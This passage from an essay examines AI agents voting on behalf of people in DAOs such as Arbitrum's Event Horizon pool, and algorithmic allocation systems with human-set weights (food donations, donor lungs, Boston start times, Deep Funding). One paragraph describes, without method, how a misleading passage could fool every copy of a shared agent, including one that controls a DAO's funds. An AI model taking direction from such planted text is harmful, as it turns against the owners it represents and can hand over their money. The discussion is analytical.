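Even if each person has only one agent, the agent still has to know how that person would vote. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) tests two roles for the agent by giving language models a voter's biography and a policy proposal and asking for a yes or no vote. A delegate follows the person's own preferences, while a trustee votes for what it considers the person's long-term interests. The model can vote differently for the same person depending on which role it has.

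Suppose an angler wants the largest possible catch this year. An AI agent acting as a delegate would vote for that, while one acting as a trustee might vote for a steady catch because the angler has a young family and will fish the lake for decades. The trustee may be right about the angler's interests. But people vote on objectives so that they can choose the goals themselves, and a trustee would take over that choice as well.

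Some evidence suggests that models can act as delegates. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) used proposals from the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Models trained on people's answers to some proposals predicted those people's other answers better than a rule that assumed everyone sided with their preferred candidate. Adding the models' predictions to a survey sample also gave a better estimate of what all the participants wanted. That is useful for surveys, but predicting better than a party-line rule is a modest standard for a model that would cast someone's ballot.

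*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), which proposes AI proxies for shareholders, reviews earlier tests of how well models predict people's views. Some found that models predict the views of majority groups better than those of minorities and can caricature groups. Models predict more accurately, and with less of this bias, when they have more information about the individual. A faithful proxy may therefore need a detailed record of the shareholder's opinions, which many people would hesitate to provide.

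The largest test used real votes from decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), groups whose members vote with digital tokens and whose software can carry out the results. In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) gave an AI agent 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. When the agent could see forum discussions and the vote count so far, its choice matched the final result in 92.5 percent of cases, compared with an average of 76.6 percent for human voters. Without either, it still matched the result in 91.7 percent of cases.

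That comparison makes the agent look better than it should. The paper also breaks the results down by type of proposal, and the average of those figures, weighted by the number of proposals, is about 88 percent for people. Most of the votes were also easy to predict, because the winning option received an average of 94 percent of the voting power.

On the 156 contested proposals, where the winner had no more than 60 percent, the agent matched the result only 54.2 percent of the time. A single ballot is most likely to affect the result in these votes. In votes between two options, the agent matched 99 percent of results when the proposal called for a change, but only 64 percent when it did not. A voter who approved every proposed change would probably have a similar record.

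Capponi and colleagues suggest that the agent could stand in for an average voter, but they told it to choose whatever would help the organization grow in the long run and gave it no individual's preferences to follow. Matching the majority is also a poor test of a proxy, since a voter in the minority needs an agent that votes against the majority.

### When many voters share one model

Event Horizon, a project that runs AI voters for a DAO, asks whether it would be better to have 10 people voting by hand or 10,000 agents that match their owners' preferences 90 percent of the time. It considers the answer clear, but whether it's right depends on how the agents' errors are distributed.

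Suppose 5,500 of 10,000 people favour an objective that helps the worst-off, the rest oppose it, and 1,000 of their agents vote the wrong way by mistake. If the mistakes are random, they affect about 550 supporters and 450 opponents, so the objective receives about 5,400 votes and still wins. If all the mistakes affect supporters, it receives 4,500 and loses. Agents built on one model could easily make such one-sided mistakes, for instance by misreading the same sentence in the proposal.

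Shared models also weaken one of the main benefits of a large electorate, which is that individual errors tend to cancel out. Suppose 101 voters each have a 60 percent chance of correctly judging which of two objectives would give the community more of what it wants. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If 20 of them rely on the same model and always vote alike, the majority is right about 73 percent of the time. With 50 such voters, the figure falls to 60 percent, the same as for a single voter.

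The problem gets worse if the optimizer uses the same model. In the earlier example of the three workers, the planner overlooked that the best-paid worker could move away. Independent voters might have noticed the mistake, but agents prone to the same mistake would probably approve the plan. In the LLM Economist, one small model played the planner and every worker, so the experiment couldn't test how much a second opinion would help.

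An attacker can also exploit the use of many copies of the same agent, because a misleading passage that fools one is likely to fool them all. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) warns that malicious actors could trick AI agents even when the agents share their owners' goals, and that owners who trust their agents too much may fail to notice. The same paper describes Ailve DAO, which uses a single AI agent to manage all proposals, control voting results and pay out funds, so fooling that agent could be enough to take the money.

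### AI delegates in a blockchain organization

In September 2024, the DAO that governs the Arbitrum blockchain network lent Event Horizon the voting power of 7 million of its ARB tokens for a year. A member's influence usually depends on how many tokens they hold, so small holders have little reason to vote. Event Horizon ran a pool that anyone could join and that voted all its tokens as one bloc.

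For the first six months, only about 10 to 15 people voted on each proposal. The organizers concluded from calls with users that reading proposals and forum arguments took too much time, so they introduced AI agents. Each person spent less than two minutes answering a few questions, and their agent then voted on every proposal. Users could see in advance how their agent would vote and could intervene. Within two weeks, the number of voters rose to 150.

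It was less clear how many people those voters represented. A weak identity check had recently allowed one person to pose as several, which is known as a sybil attack. Event Horizon responded by limiting how many agents could come from one internet address and blocking tools that hide a user's location, but acknowledged that it could not be certain each agent belonged to a different person.

The pool's design made such attacks attractive because each participant had an equal say, so extra accounts brought extra influence. Splitting tokens among many accounts gains nothing when influence depends on the number of tokens held. By Event Horizon's figures, each participant represented about 43,000 tokens, worth around $21,500. A group of 151 fake agents could have outvoted 150 real ones and controlled all 7 million tokens.

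In May 2025, L2BEAT, a group that votes on behalf of other Arbitrum members, asked the DAO to reconsider. By then the pool was the 19th most powerful voter, almost entirely because of the loan. L2BEAT wanted members to approve the move to AI agents, which was not in the original plan, and to decide how much voting power the pool should keep.

In the forum discussion of Sinkas's *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, another voting group, SEEDGov, noted that the pool now had 187 active agents, although only 18 individuals had voted in December, and asked who controlled the agents. Other members liked the experiment but thought it had too much power. One objected that replacing people with AI contradicts the reason for having DAOs.

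The option to cut the pool to 100,000 tokens won, and an update in the proposal's forum thread reported that the return of the other 6.9 million had begun. The pool's agents had voted to give up nearly all their influence, with 189 votes for the cut and 25 for leaving the pool's power unchanged, although Event Horizon's founder had also backed the proposal.

The pool was similarly one-sided on a proposal about turnout requirements, which it supported by 199 votes to 20, according to Goverland. Agents with the same design could tend to vote alike, or their owners could simply have agreed, as most DAO votes are lopsided. Someone would have to ask the owners how they would have voted to tell these explanations apart.

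Event Horizon had also offered to abstain whenever a vote was contentious and the pool was likely to decide it. This would have made the pool safe but mostly pointless, because it would have voted only when its votes were unlikely to change the result.

Arbitrum's members could correct the experiment because people still held most of the voting power. *QOC DAO* (2025) describes a design whose final stage would remove this check. AI agents modelled on groups of stakeholders would score each proposal against weighted criteria, and the DAO would accept the result without human review. Whoever writes the group profiles and sets the weights would decide whose views count, and any group without a profile would be left out, although *QOC DAO* calls the process unbiased.

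Turnout among human voters in DAOs often falls well below 10 percent, and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a study of two large DAOs, Compound and Uniswap, in which three to five voters could decide most proposals. AI agents could bring in people who now stay away, or they could concentrate power further if a few sophisticated agents dominate. Developers are already preparing for groups made up of agents. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026) reports that one draft, from October 2026, sets out shared procedures for agents' decisions.

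### Whether AI agents should have votes of their own

The LLM Economist's workers followed personas that the researchers gave them, and Event Horizon's agents followed their users' answers, so none of these agents voted on its own behalf. A claim to a vote usually rests on having interests that can be served or harmed, and whether any AI system has such interests is still disputed.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that some future digital minds could have strong moral claims, perhaps stronger than people's, because they might have more intense experiences or gain more welfare from the same resources. They also stress that such minds could multiply quickly. If every copy had an equal vote, copies of one mind could become a majority before the next election. A society that recognized these minds as citizens would have to limit copying, give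 copies less than a full vote, or accept that whoever copies fastest will govern.

Computer scientist Joanna Bryson's *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) argues against treating machines as persons and holds that people should remain responsible for them, because people design and own machines and decide what they pursue. This argument is especially strong for votes, because a developer who can choose an agent's goals can also choose how it votes. Giving the agent a vote could therefore amount to giving its developer an extra one.

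The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has described a dilemma in deciding whether to give AI systems rights. If society denies rights to systems that are persons, it may wrong them terribly, but if it grants rights to systems that are not, it may sacrifice human interests for nothing. Wrongly granting the vote is harder to undo than wrongly withholding it. A community can extend the vote later, but once it has given the vote to millions of copies of an AI system, it may no longer have the votes to take it back.

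A community could also count the welfare of AI systems without letting them vote, much as it can protect children who are too young to vote, by including their utilities in the objective. But if the objective is the sum of everyone's utility, a thousand identical agents count a thousand times, and the optimizer may direct resources to them at people's expense. Those thousand agents would count no more than one if the objective were instead the utility of the worst-off member. Voters who chose the sum when only people counted might want to reconsider once AI systems are included.

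*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a proposed law that would allow AI agents to manage businesses. An agent can manage a business without having interests of its own, so the proposal doesn't settle whether AI agents should vote as citizens.

### Limiting the influence of AI voters

If a community wants only people to count, the most direct remedy is to give each person one vote, however many agents they use. A hundred agents working for one angler would then share a single ballot, so copying an agent would add no votes. People could still use agents to help them decide how to vote.

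Limiting each person to one vote requires proof of personhood, a check that each account belongs to a different living human. A town can use its existing list of voters. An online community may need identity documents, face or iris scans, or confirmation from other members, and each method excludes some people or collects sensitive data. A weak check can fail, as Event Horizon's did. Even a strong check can't establish who decided how to vote, because a person can rent out an account or approve whatever an agent suggests.

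Another remedy is to cap the share of votes that AI agents can cast. *Toward Web 4.0* includes such a cap in its model but notes that no current DAO enforces one. If agents may cast at most a share s of all ballots, they can raise the median no higher than a fraction 1 / (2(1 − s)) of the way up the ranked human ballots. A cap of 10 percent would limit them to the 56th percentile, and a cap of 25 percent to the 67th. To enforce the cap, the community would have to recognize which ballots came from agents, but anyone can copy an AI's answer onto a form by hand.

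A cap on how many people may delegate to the same model would address shared errors more directly. But some people would not get their preferred agent, and models from different companies may still make similar mistakes.

Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* describes a proposal by Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, for personal AI agents that vote on routine matters and return important or unclear ones to their owners. Each agent would learn from its owner's writing and stated values. In its response, *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, BeTrueCore accepts that low turnout is a problem but argues that people should keep voting themselves, with cryptography to keep their ballots secret.

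Buterin's rule would leave agents little to do in a community that votes on goals. The optimizer already handles routine choices, and a vote on goals is the kind of decision an agent should return to its owner. The agent could still explain the options or check the optimizer's forecasts, preferably using a different model from the optimizer's.

Hanson proposes relying less on equal votes. In *Sovereignty by Markets*, a podcast interview (Alsop), he argues that institutions should work equally well whether the participants are people or machines. Betting markets can admit traders without checking whether they're human, whereas systems with one vote per person can't. A trader who divides 1,000 dollars among a hundred accounts still has only 1,000 dollars to bet. Errors shared by many traders also matter less, because other traders can profit from correcting them.

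This works for forecasts, where later events can show who was right, but it doesn't help with choosing goals. Wealthy traders influence prices more than poor ones do. That may be acceptable when they are predicting how many fish a quota will leave in the lake, but few communities would let wealth decide how the lake should be used. In futarchy, elected representatives still define welfare, so someone has to decide who may vote for them.

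## Allocation systems in which people set the weights

Some organizations have asked people for their priorities and then used an algorithm to share out something scarce. Four documented cases concern food donations, donor lungs, school start times and software grants. None combines a binding vote on the objective with an optimizer that chooses the rules.

| What the system allocates | Who set the priorities | What the algorithm does | Who has the final say |
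|---|---|---|---|
| Donated food in Pittsburgh | Donors, recipients, volunteers and staff | Ranks recipients for each donation | A dispatcher |
| Donor lungs in the United States | A committee, advised by the transplant community | Scores each patient | The national transplant network |
| School start times in Boston | Officials, after surveying families | Searches for a timetable | The school district |
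| Grants for Ethereum software | Expert jurors | Predicts the jurors' judgments | A market, which jurors can overrule |

### Food donations in Pittsburgh

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, matches surplus food from shops and kitchens with shelters, food pantries and similar organizations, and volunteers deliver it. Employees called dispatchers choose who gets each donation. In 2018, 20 percent of the recipient organizations received 70 percent of the donations, partly because dispatchers tended to pick those they had chosen recently. The charity wanted to spread the food more fairly, but its staff were unsure how to weigh need against driving distance.

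In *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit et al., 2019), 23 donors, recipients, volunteers and staff members each looked at 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients and decided which one in each pair should get a donation. The invented recipients differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and the time since their last donation. A program learned from the answers how much weight each person gave each factor. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, and ten of them judged that the learned model represented them better than their own rules did.

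For each donation, every participant's model then votes by ranking the available recipients. A Borda count combines the rankings, and a dispatcher chooses from the top twelve. Nearly all participants thought some groups should have more say than others. On average, they gave 46 percent of the votes to staff, 24 percent to recipients, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. Only three staff members took part, so each had about 15 votes out of 100, compared with about 3 for each recipient or volunteer and fewer than 2 for each donor.

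*WeBuildAI* tested the system on records of 1,760 past donations. The Gini coefficient of the number of donations per organization fell from 0.68 under the dispatchers to 0.42. The system also sent food to poorer areas and cut the median distance from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. Because the test used old records, it could not show whether recipients would have accepted the deliveries or volunteers would have agreed to drive them.

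Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini coefficient of 0.32, so spreading the food more evenly didn't require anyone's values. The participants' weights helped direct food to poorer areas without making drives longer. The researchers did not compare the system with one whose weights they or the charity had picked, so the test did not measure how much the vote contributed.

The charity later adopted a simpler tool. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes software called Suggested Nonprofits, which grew out of a partnership with Lee. The software removes organizations that are closed or can't take the food, then favours those that are nearby or haven't had a donation for a while, but a dispatcher still decides. It leaves out local food insecurity because the data have gaps. The description doesn't mention voting models.

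Distance and time since the last donation are also the two factors the charity's staff weighted most heavily in the study. The other groups spread their weight more evenly across needs such as poverty and access to food. The working tool is therefore closer to the staff's priorities than to the combined ones, though the missing data may explain this.

The charity has continued to use AI for other tasks. *RescueLens* (2025) presents a language model that sorts volunteers' feedback and suggests which donors and recipients to follow up with. The model found 96 percent of the problems volunteers had reported, and 71 percent of the problems it flagged were real. Volunteers can therefore influence the service through complaints, but they don't set any weights. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a similar use of voting models in AI systems built from many people's models,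 but does not implement it.

### Donor lungs in the United States

The United States used to rank lung patients by sorting them into classes with hard boundaries. A patient just inside a distance limit could come ahead of a sicker patient just outside it. Since March 2023, a system called continuous distribution has given each patient a single score that combines several priorities. Weimer, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, lists its five goals:

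- prevent deaths on the waiting list
- improve long-term survival after a transplant
- help patients who are medically harder to match
- give more opportunities to groups such as children and people who have donated an organ
- place organs efficiently, taking distance into account.

The weights can decide who gets the lungs. Suppose the score has only three parts, each rated from 0 to 1, and two patients are waiting (all the numbers are invented):

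| Patient | Urgency | Is a child | Closeness to the donor | Score with weights of 60, 20 and 20 | Score with weights of 80, 10 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 68 | 59 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 60 | 75 |

Patient A ranks first under one set of weights and patient B under the other. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a child who lives nearby ranks above a more urgent patient.

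To choose the weights, analysts first worked out what priorities were implied by the old rules, which had no explicit list of weights. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) used records of past rankings to estimate composite scores that would approximate those rankings.

The analysts then asked what the priorities should be, using a method called the analytic hierarchy process. Participants compare two priorities at a time and say how much more important one is. Someone who considers urgency three times as important as distance, and access for children twice as important as distance, would give urgency a weight of 50 percent, access for children 33 percent and distance 17 percent. People's answers are rarely this consistent, so the method calculates the weights that best fit them.

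The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the national rules, opened this exercise to the transplant community from August 4 to October 1, 2020. Its lung committee discussed the results two weeks later, according to the committee's minutes (OPTN, 2020), and then prepared to repeat the exercise itself on October 23. According to the minutes, the results "can help inform" the weights, so the participants' answers were only advisory.

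UNOS, the organization that ran the system for OPTN, wanted to distinguish clinical decisions from ethical ones. A statistical model can estimate how long a patient is likely to survive without a transplant, but how much that estimate should count is a value judgment. This distinction is close to the proposal's separation of facts and values.

However, the participants weighted patients' characteristics, not results for the population. Someone who wanted fewer deaths on the waiting list still had to judge how much weight urgency should get. The heart-transplant study described earlier required less technical knowledge because its participants compared the results of whole allocation systems, but no hospital has to follow the resulting policy.

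Before the March 2023 change, Alcorn, of UNOS, reported that initial modelling predicted waiting-list mortality would fall by more than a third. *Transplant Access, Waitlist Outcomes, and Survival Among Candidates With Lung-Liver Listing Intent* cites early national analyses suggesting that some previously disadvantaged patients, including those who need several organs, have since gained better access. Comparing patients before and after the change can't separate the effects of the new weights from those of other changes in medicine over the same period.

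The shortage of donor lungs also remains, and any change in the weights that moves one patient up the waiting list moves another down. *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* reports that 3,710 people joined the list in 2024 and nearly 1,000 were still waiting at the end of the year.

### School start times in Boston

Boston's school district used one team's optimization methods for two problems. It kept the bus routes but dropped the new start times.

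Boston Public Schools held a competition for better bus routes in the winter of 2016, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* (Bertsimas, Delarue and colleagues, 2020) reports that the team's algorithm cut the number of buses by 7 percent in the summer of 2017. The 74, an education news site, reported that the algorithm did in 30 minutes work that had taken ten employees 3,000 hours.

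Start times were harder because they affect both the buses and families' daily lives. If three schools each need 20 buses and all start at 8:30, the district needs 60 buses. If they start an hour apart, 20 buses may be enough for all three, but one school has to start at 7:30. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) cites medical evidence that early starts harm high school students. Starting high schools later can mean starting younger children earlier, unless the district pays for more buses.

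The optimizer balanced the preferences families gave in a survey against costs, students' health and fairness between groups. Families protested the resulting plan, and the district shelved it. The education news site K-12 Dive quotes Bertsimas as saying that when a change harms people's own children, "it is hard to see the big picture".

Lee and colleagues instead blame the plan's design, which they say tried to reduce racial disparities but overlooked other values and constraints that mattered to the people affected. They were not studying Boston, and neither explanation comes from a systematic study of the protesters.

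Both explanations are compatible with a plan that scores well overall. Suppose a new timetable raises the scores of 70 families by 1 point each and lowers the scores of 30 families by 2 points each. The total improves by 10, but the 30 families have good reason to object, especially if they have arranged jobs and childcare around the old times. The objective could include a penalty for large losses, or the district could cap how far any school's start time may move in one year, as Zhang and colleagues' framework does for rule changes.

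The district continued to work with the team on transport after the protests. INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies* reported that a company started by Bertsimas was in talks with almost 30 school districts about bus routes, start times or both.

### Deep Funding

To fund shared software, Vitalik Buterin proposes using AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel. Deep Funding applies this idea to the thousands of open-source projects that Ethereum relies on. Few experts know more than a small fraction of these projects, so AI models propose how to divide the money, and human jurors judge a sample of projects to determine which models to trust.

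The project began with a $200,000 prize pool from Buterin, according to kronosapiens (2025), a volunteer who helped design it. Jurors choose the more valuable of two projects and say how many times more valuable it is. In a trial run in late 2025, organizers collected about 700 comparisons of 45 projects. A contest to predict the jurors' answers drew 30 entries, and the winning model's predictions determined how the organizers divided the money.

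Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, in *Deep Funding*, then proposed replacing the contest with a prediction market in which each project's price represents its share of the funding. Traders make money if they move a price closer to the jurors' eventual assessment and lose money if they move it further away. They don't know in advance which assessments the jurors will check, so they have a reason to study every project they trade.

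The next round had 350,000 dollars to distribute. In an example from the organizers' status report, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, a project with a 10 percent share would get 35,000 dollars. If the market priced the project's own work at 80 percent of its value, the project would keep 28,000 dollars and pass 7,000 to the projects it depends on.

A project could try to keep the whole amount by buying tokens that pay out according to its originality. If it paid a dollar for each token and jurors later set its originality at 80 percent, each token would return 80 cents. The organizers argue that such attempts only create profits for other traders. But a project that spent 2,000 dollars would lose only 400 and could gain 7,000 in funding if nobody traded against it. The rules published by Gitcoin, the platform hosting the round, therefore let an evaluator override the market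 if there are signs of manipulation or the price is unstable.

At the time of the status report, model builders had placed only 1,500 dollars in trades. The starting prices came from the model that had won the trial run, so that model was probably still determining most of the division. It also had some control over which projects were considered, because it chose 80 of 201 new candidates, which the organizers then cut to 53 by hand. Deep Funding's own software and 44 projects from the trial brought the list to 98.

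### How well the jurors can steer

The jurors often disagreed when they compared Ethereum's main projects. In the data that kronosapiens analysed, pairs of jurors chose the same project 63 percent of the time, where chance alone would give 50 percent. They agreed 89 percent of the time when they compared the more varied software underneath. But these figures come from only 60 and 28 pairs of projects, respectively.

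Jurors also exaggerated differences. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, Allan Niemerg, who built the jurors' new app, reports that the typical juror called one project five times as valuable as another, but the weights that best fitted all the answers implied a typical ratio of 1.8. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as a tool called Remix. This rating, combined with the other answers, gave Solidity about 25 percent of the money, and nobody knows whether the juror wanted that.

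Niemerg's app shows jurors summaries of projects and an AI's suggested answer. It also fills in a complete set of weights for the software a project depends on, which the project's maintainers can then correct. Maintainers typically changed between four and seven of about 70 items instead of assessing them all from scratch. Several said the AI had correctly identified the most important ones.

However, this help makes it harder to tell whether the weights reflect the jurors' judgment or the AI's. Anas, in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, reasoned that most jurors would edit only a few values and so treated the AI's suggested weights as the best guide to their answers. Another entrant in the same thread found that a project's position in the AI's list provided 60 percent of their model's predictive gain. A contest that rewards predicting the jurors may therefore partly reward predicting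 the AI that advised them. The organizers could measure this effect by hiding the suggestions from a random half of the jurors.

Publishing the jurors' answers created another problem, because entrants could adjust their models to fit them. About a week before one contest closed, the organizers released the answers for the three projects that determined the public scores. One entrant used them to find a model's errors and wrote new instructions for a language model, which reduced the error score from 0.36 to 0.075. The improvement may not carry over to other projects, so spot checks have to stay secret until the models' answers are final.

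Niemerg found recruiting jurors harder than designing the app. Only about 20 jurors completed the whole process after its public launch in December 2025. According to the status report, the project collected about 500 evaluations from 50 people in total. The organizers scheduled the final division of the money for the end of Gitcoin's next funding round.

### One optimizer or several

The four systems differ in too many ways for their results to show which design is best. People involved in building or running the systems wrote most of the accounts. These accounts can show that a procedure is workable and where it ran into trouble, but they can't show how the same community would have fared if officials had chosen the weights.

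Deep Funding is the only one of these systems that makes models compete. This addresses the problem, described earlier, that nobody profits from finding a single optimizer's mistakes. The competition may be less diverse than it looks, since several entrants built on the same suggested weights. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, one entrant scored every project by hand and used a formula only to turn the scores into shares. Competition also rewards agreement with the jury, so if all the jurors undervalue the same kind of project, a model that corrects the mistake loses money.

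Boston's single optimizer worked well for bus routes, where the district and families could broadly agree on running fewer buses without worsening service. *WeBuildAI* similarly suggests that an organization can design an algorithm without participation if everyone accepts the measure of success. When people disagree about the goal, a second optimizer would find another way to pursue the chosen goal but wouldn't settle whether it is the right one.

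### Published weights or learned preferences

A short list of weights is easy to inspect. A doctor can see why one patient's lung score is higher than another's, and a critic can recalculate the ranking with different weights. The food charity's 23 models could represent more varied preferences, but the whole group's decision was harder to state.

Learned preferences also depend on how researchers ask the questions. When one of the charity's staff members wrote a scoring rule, it favoured areas with low incomes and high poverty. When she compared pairs of recipients, she thought of daily operations and gave priority to travel time. She chose the model based on her comparisons, but either could reasonably count as her view.

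The learned model predicted 56 percent of one volunteer's new answers, while the volunteer's own rule predicted 80 percent. Eight of the 23 participants left before the session in which people checked their models, but the final system still included their models. A written weight can also misrepresent someone, but the person can spot the mistake without reviewing dozens of predictions.

### Affected people or experts

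The people who ate the donated food had the most at stake, but they took no part in the Pittsburgh study. Staff at the recipient organizations represented their interests instead. This was practical, because the charity had no contact details for the people themselves, and Lee and colleagues expected them to know too little about the delivery service.

Nearly all the participants gave the charity's staff the largest share of the votes because the staff knew the whole operation. That may be sensible for judging which deliveries are feasible, but it also gave three employees almost half the votes on how much weight to give poverty.

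The people affected may also have a reason to exaggerate. Lee and colleagues consider this unlikely in their system because each model takes part in many unpredictable decisions. But a food pantry in a poor area would gain from a higher weight on poverty in most of those decisions, whichever donations arrived. The study did not test whether recipients would act on this incentive once real food depended on their answers.

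Deep Funding relies mainly on experts with no direct stake in the result, but they also have little reason to spend hours judging software. Niemerg therefore recommends that a project qualify for money only if someone connected with it completes the evaluation. This would bring in people who know the software well, but it would also let them judge their own projects and competing ones. A three-person panel decides which judgments count, and one of its members also helps run the round. The organizers acknowledge that this panel has significant power and have invited suggestions for a better design.

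### Changing the weights afterwards

Valapour describes the lung score as modular, so OPTN can adjust one part as the transplant community's values change. Redesigning the whole system took much longer. According to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, OPTN's board approved the general approach in December 2018, more than four years before the first patients received lungs under it. Patients need some stability, but a slow process also prolongs mistakes.

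The food charity's participants could retrain their models during the study, and the researchers hoped to let people join or update their models at any time. The charity later adopted a software tool whose designers set the ranking. Deep Funding can recruit a new jury for each round, but jurors can't easily see how one answer will change the final shares.

Boston's families could answer a survey before the optimizer ran, but protest was their main way to change a result they disliked. A district could instead publish several timetables, each based on different weights, and show which schools would gain or lose under each. *Policy Analytics in Public School Operations* (Bertsimas and Delarue) describes a step in this direction. In 2021, a district used a simplified version of the paper's algorithm to compare the costs of several plans before choosing where students would attend school that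 summer.

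## Can goals be separated from means?

Critics of separating value-setting from optimization think many public decisions are more like Boston's school start times than its bus routes. They argue that people can't settle on a goal without knowing how the optimizer will pursue it, and that no formula includes everything people care about.

### Learning what a goal costs

The political scientist Charles Lindblom made the classic case against ranking values first and choosing policies afterwards in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He imagines an administrator in charge of inflation policy. A fully rational administrator would list every relevant value, such as full employment, business profit and the protection of small savings. The administrator would then work out how much of one value is worth giving up for another, and find the policy that attains the most overall. Lindblom contrasts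 this enormous task with a simpler method, in which the administrator aims to keep prices level, considers a few other goals and ignores the rest.

With the simpler method, people choose goals and policies together. The University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?* summarizes Lindblom's argument that the test of a good policy is then whether analysts agree on it, even if they disagree about its purpose. One angler may support a spring closure because it protects spawning fish, and another because it keeps crowds away. They can agree on the closure today, but if they had to vote on objectives, they would argue about the formula first.

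Voters also need to know what they would have to give up to reach a goal. Bleeding Heart Libertarians gives the example of choosing between environmental protection and economic growth, which nobody can do sensibly without knowing how much of one they must give up for the other. In *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* (2007), the economist Tyler Cowen makes a similar objection to futarchy, Hanson's plan to vote on values and bet on beliefs. Cowen doubts that the two can be separated so easily.

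Suppose a voter in the three-worker economy wants to help the lowest-paid worker. Raising the tax from 0 to 10 percent increases that worker's utility by about 0.33 and lowers mean utility by 0.02. Raising it from 34 to 44 percent increases the worker's utility by only 0.04 and lowers the mean by 0.18. Many people would want the first increase and reject the second, but the goal "help the worst-off" supports both.

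An optimizer can produce these figures before the vote, which the administrator in Lindblom's 1959 paper could not do. People can also vote again after living with the result. These replies work when the forecasts are good and mistakes are reversible. If pursuing an objective empties the lake in its first term, voters learn of the harm too late to reverse it. The objection therefore holds against a single vote on abstract goals, but not against repeated votes on goals whose expected effects are published.

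### Means that people care about

People often have views on the means themselves. Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation* gives the example of traffic congestion, which a city could reduce with highways or mass transit. Some residents want trains regardless of their effect on traffic, so an optimizer that scores only travel times would leave out part of what they want.

The usual reply is to add constraints, which are limits that the optimizer may not cross however much its score would improve. Suppose a community wants to stop illegal fishing, and an optimizer compares four ways of enforcing the quota, with invented scores:

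| Enforcement rule | Illegal catch prevented |
|---|---|
| Close the lake to everyone after any offence | 95 percent |
| Track every angler's phone | 90 percent |
| Search freezers in people's homes | 85 percent |
| Check boats at the ramp | 60 percent |

The optimizer chooses to close the lake. If the community then forbids punishing people for what others did, the optimizer switches to tracking phones. If the community also bans tracking, the optimizer switches to home searches, and it moves to checks at the ramp only after a third ban. Most people would recognize all three rejected rules as bad when they saw them, but few would think to ban them all beforehand. An optimizer that searched more options would also find more rules that nobody had thought to forbid.

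Having people review the final rule is therefore safer than relying on the list of constraints to be complete. A council could reject a rule before it takes effect and add the reason to the list. The optimizer could also report how much each constraint worsens the best achievable result. In the three-worker economy, a 30 percent limit on the tax would lower the worst-off worker's best possible utility by 0.08, and voters could decide whether the limit justified that loss.

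However, there are some rights that a majority should not be able to trade away, whatever it would gain. The philosopher Thomas Christiano, a leading defender of the split between goals and means, holds that a democratic decision loses its authority if it violates equal democratic or liberal rights, or a basic economic minimum. In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015), he bases these limits on the same principle as democracy, that people should be able to see that society treats them as equals. On this view, some constraints come before the vote on objectives.

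Due process, including the right to a hearing and an appeal, is harder to protect with a constraint. A constraint can require a hearing, but the hearing means little if the official has to follow the optimizer's rule whatever the person says. Separating goals from means suits rules that apply to everyone, such as a tax schedule, better than judgments about individuals.

Cowen also values democracy more for letting people express themselves and maintaining public morale and cohesion than for finding the best policies. A vote on objectives would still let people express their values, but it's unclear whether adjusting weights in a formula would bring them together.

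### Goodhart's law

Any objective a computer can maximize is a proxy, a measurement that stands in for what people want. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose anglers want a healthy wild walleye stock, and the optimizer's objective is the number of fish counted in the autumn net survey. It can spend its budget on two kinds of project. Restoring spawning grounds raises both the wild stock and the count, by 10 points for the first project, 8 for the second, 6 for the third and 4 for the fourth. Each release of hatchery fish near the nets raises the count by 5 points but lowers the wild stock by 3, because the hatchery fish compete with wild fish for food.

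| Projects the optimizer can afford | Gain in the survey count | Gain in the wild stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 24 | 24 |
| 6 | 39 | 15 |
| 10 | 59 | 3 |

A test with up to three projects would reveal no problem. From the fourth project on, hatchery fish raise the count more than restoration does, so the optimizer, which works perfectly throughout, keeps raising the score while the wild stock declines.

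Chance can also make a rule's score differ from its true value. Suppose an optimizer tests many rules, and each score is the rule's true value plus a random error, where values and errors follow bell curves of the same width. On average, half of the winner's lead over a typical rule is error. If each curve has a standard deviation of one unit, the highest-scoring of 10 rules is overrated by about 1.1 units on average, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 by about 2.3. The larger search still finds a better rule, so in this case the proxy causes voters to overestimate the rule but doesn't make it harmful.

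David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant identified four variants of the law, which are listed in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026). The regressional variant is the random error in the last example. In the extremal variant, a measure that works in ordinary conditions fails in extreme ones. In the causal variant, raising the measure doesn't achieve the goal, as with the hatchery fish. In the adversarial variant, people manipulate the measure for their own aims, as when a lodge owner releases fish before the survey to win a larger quota.

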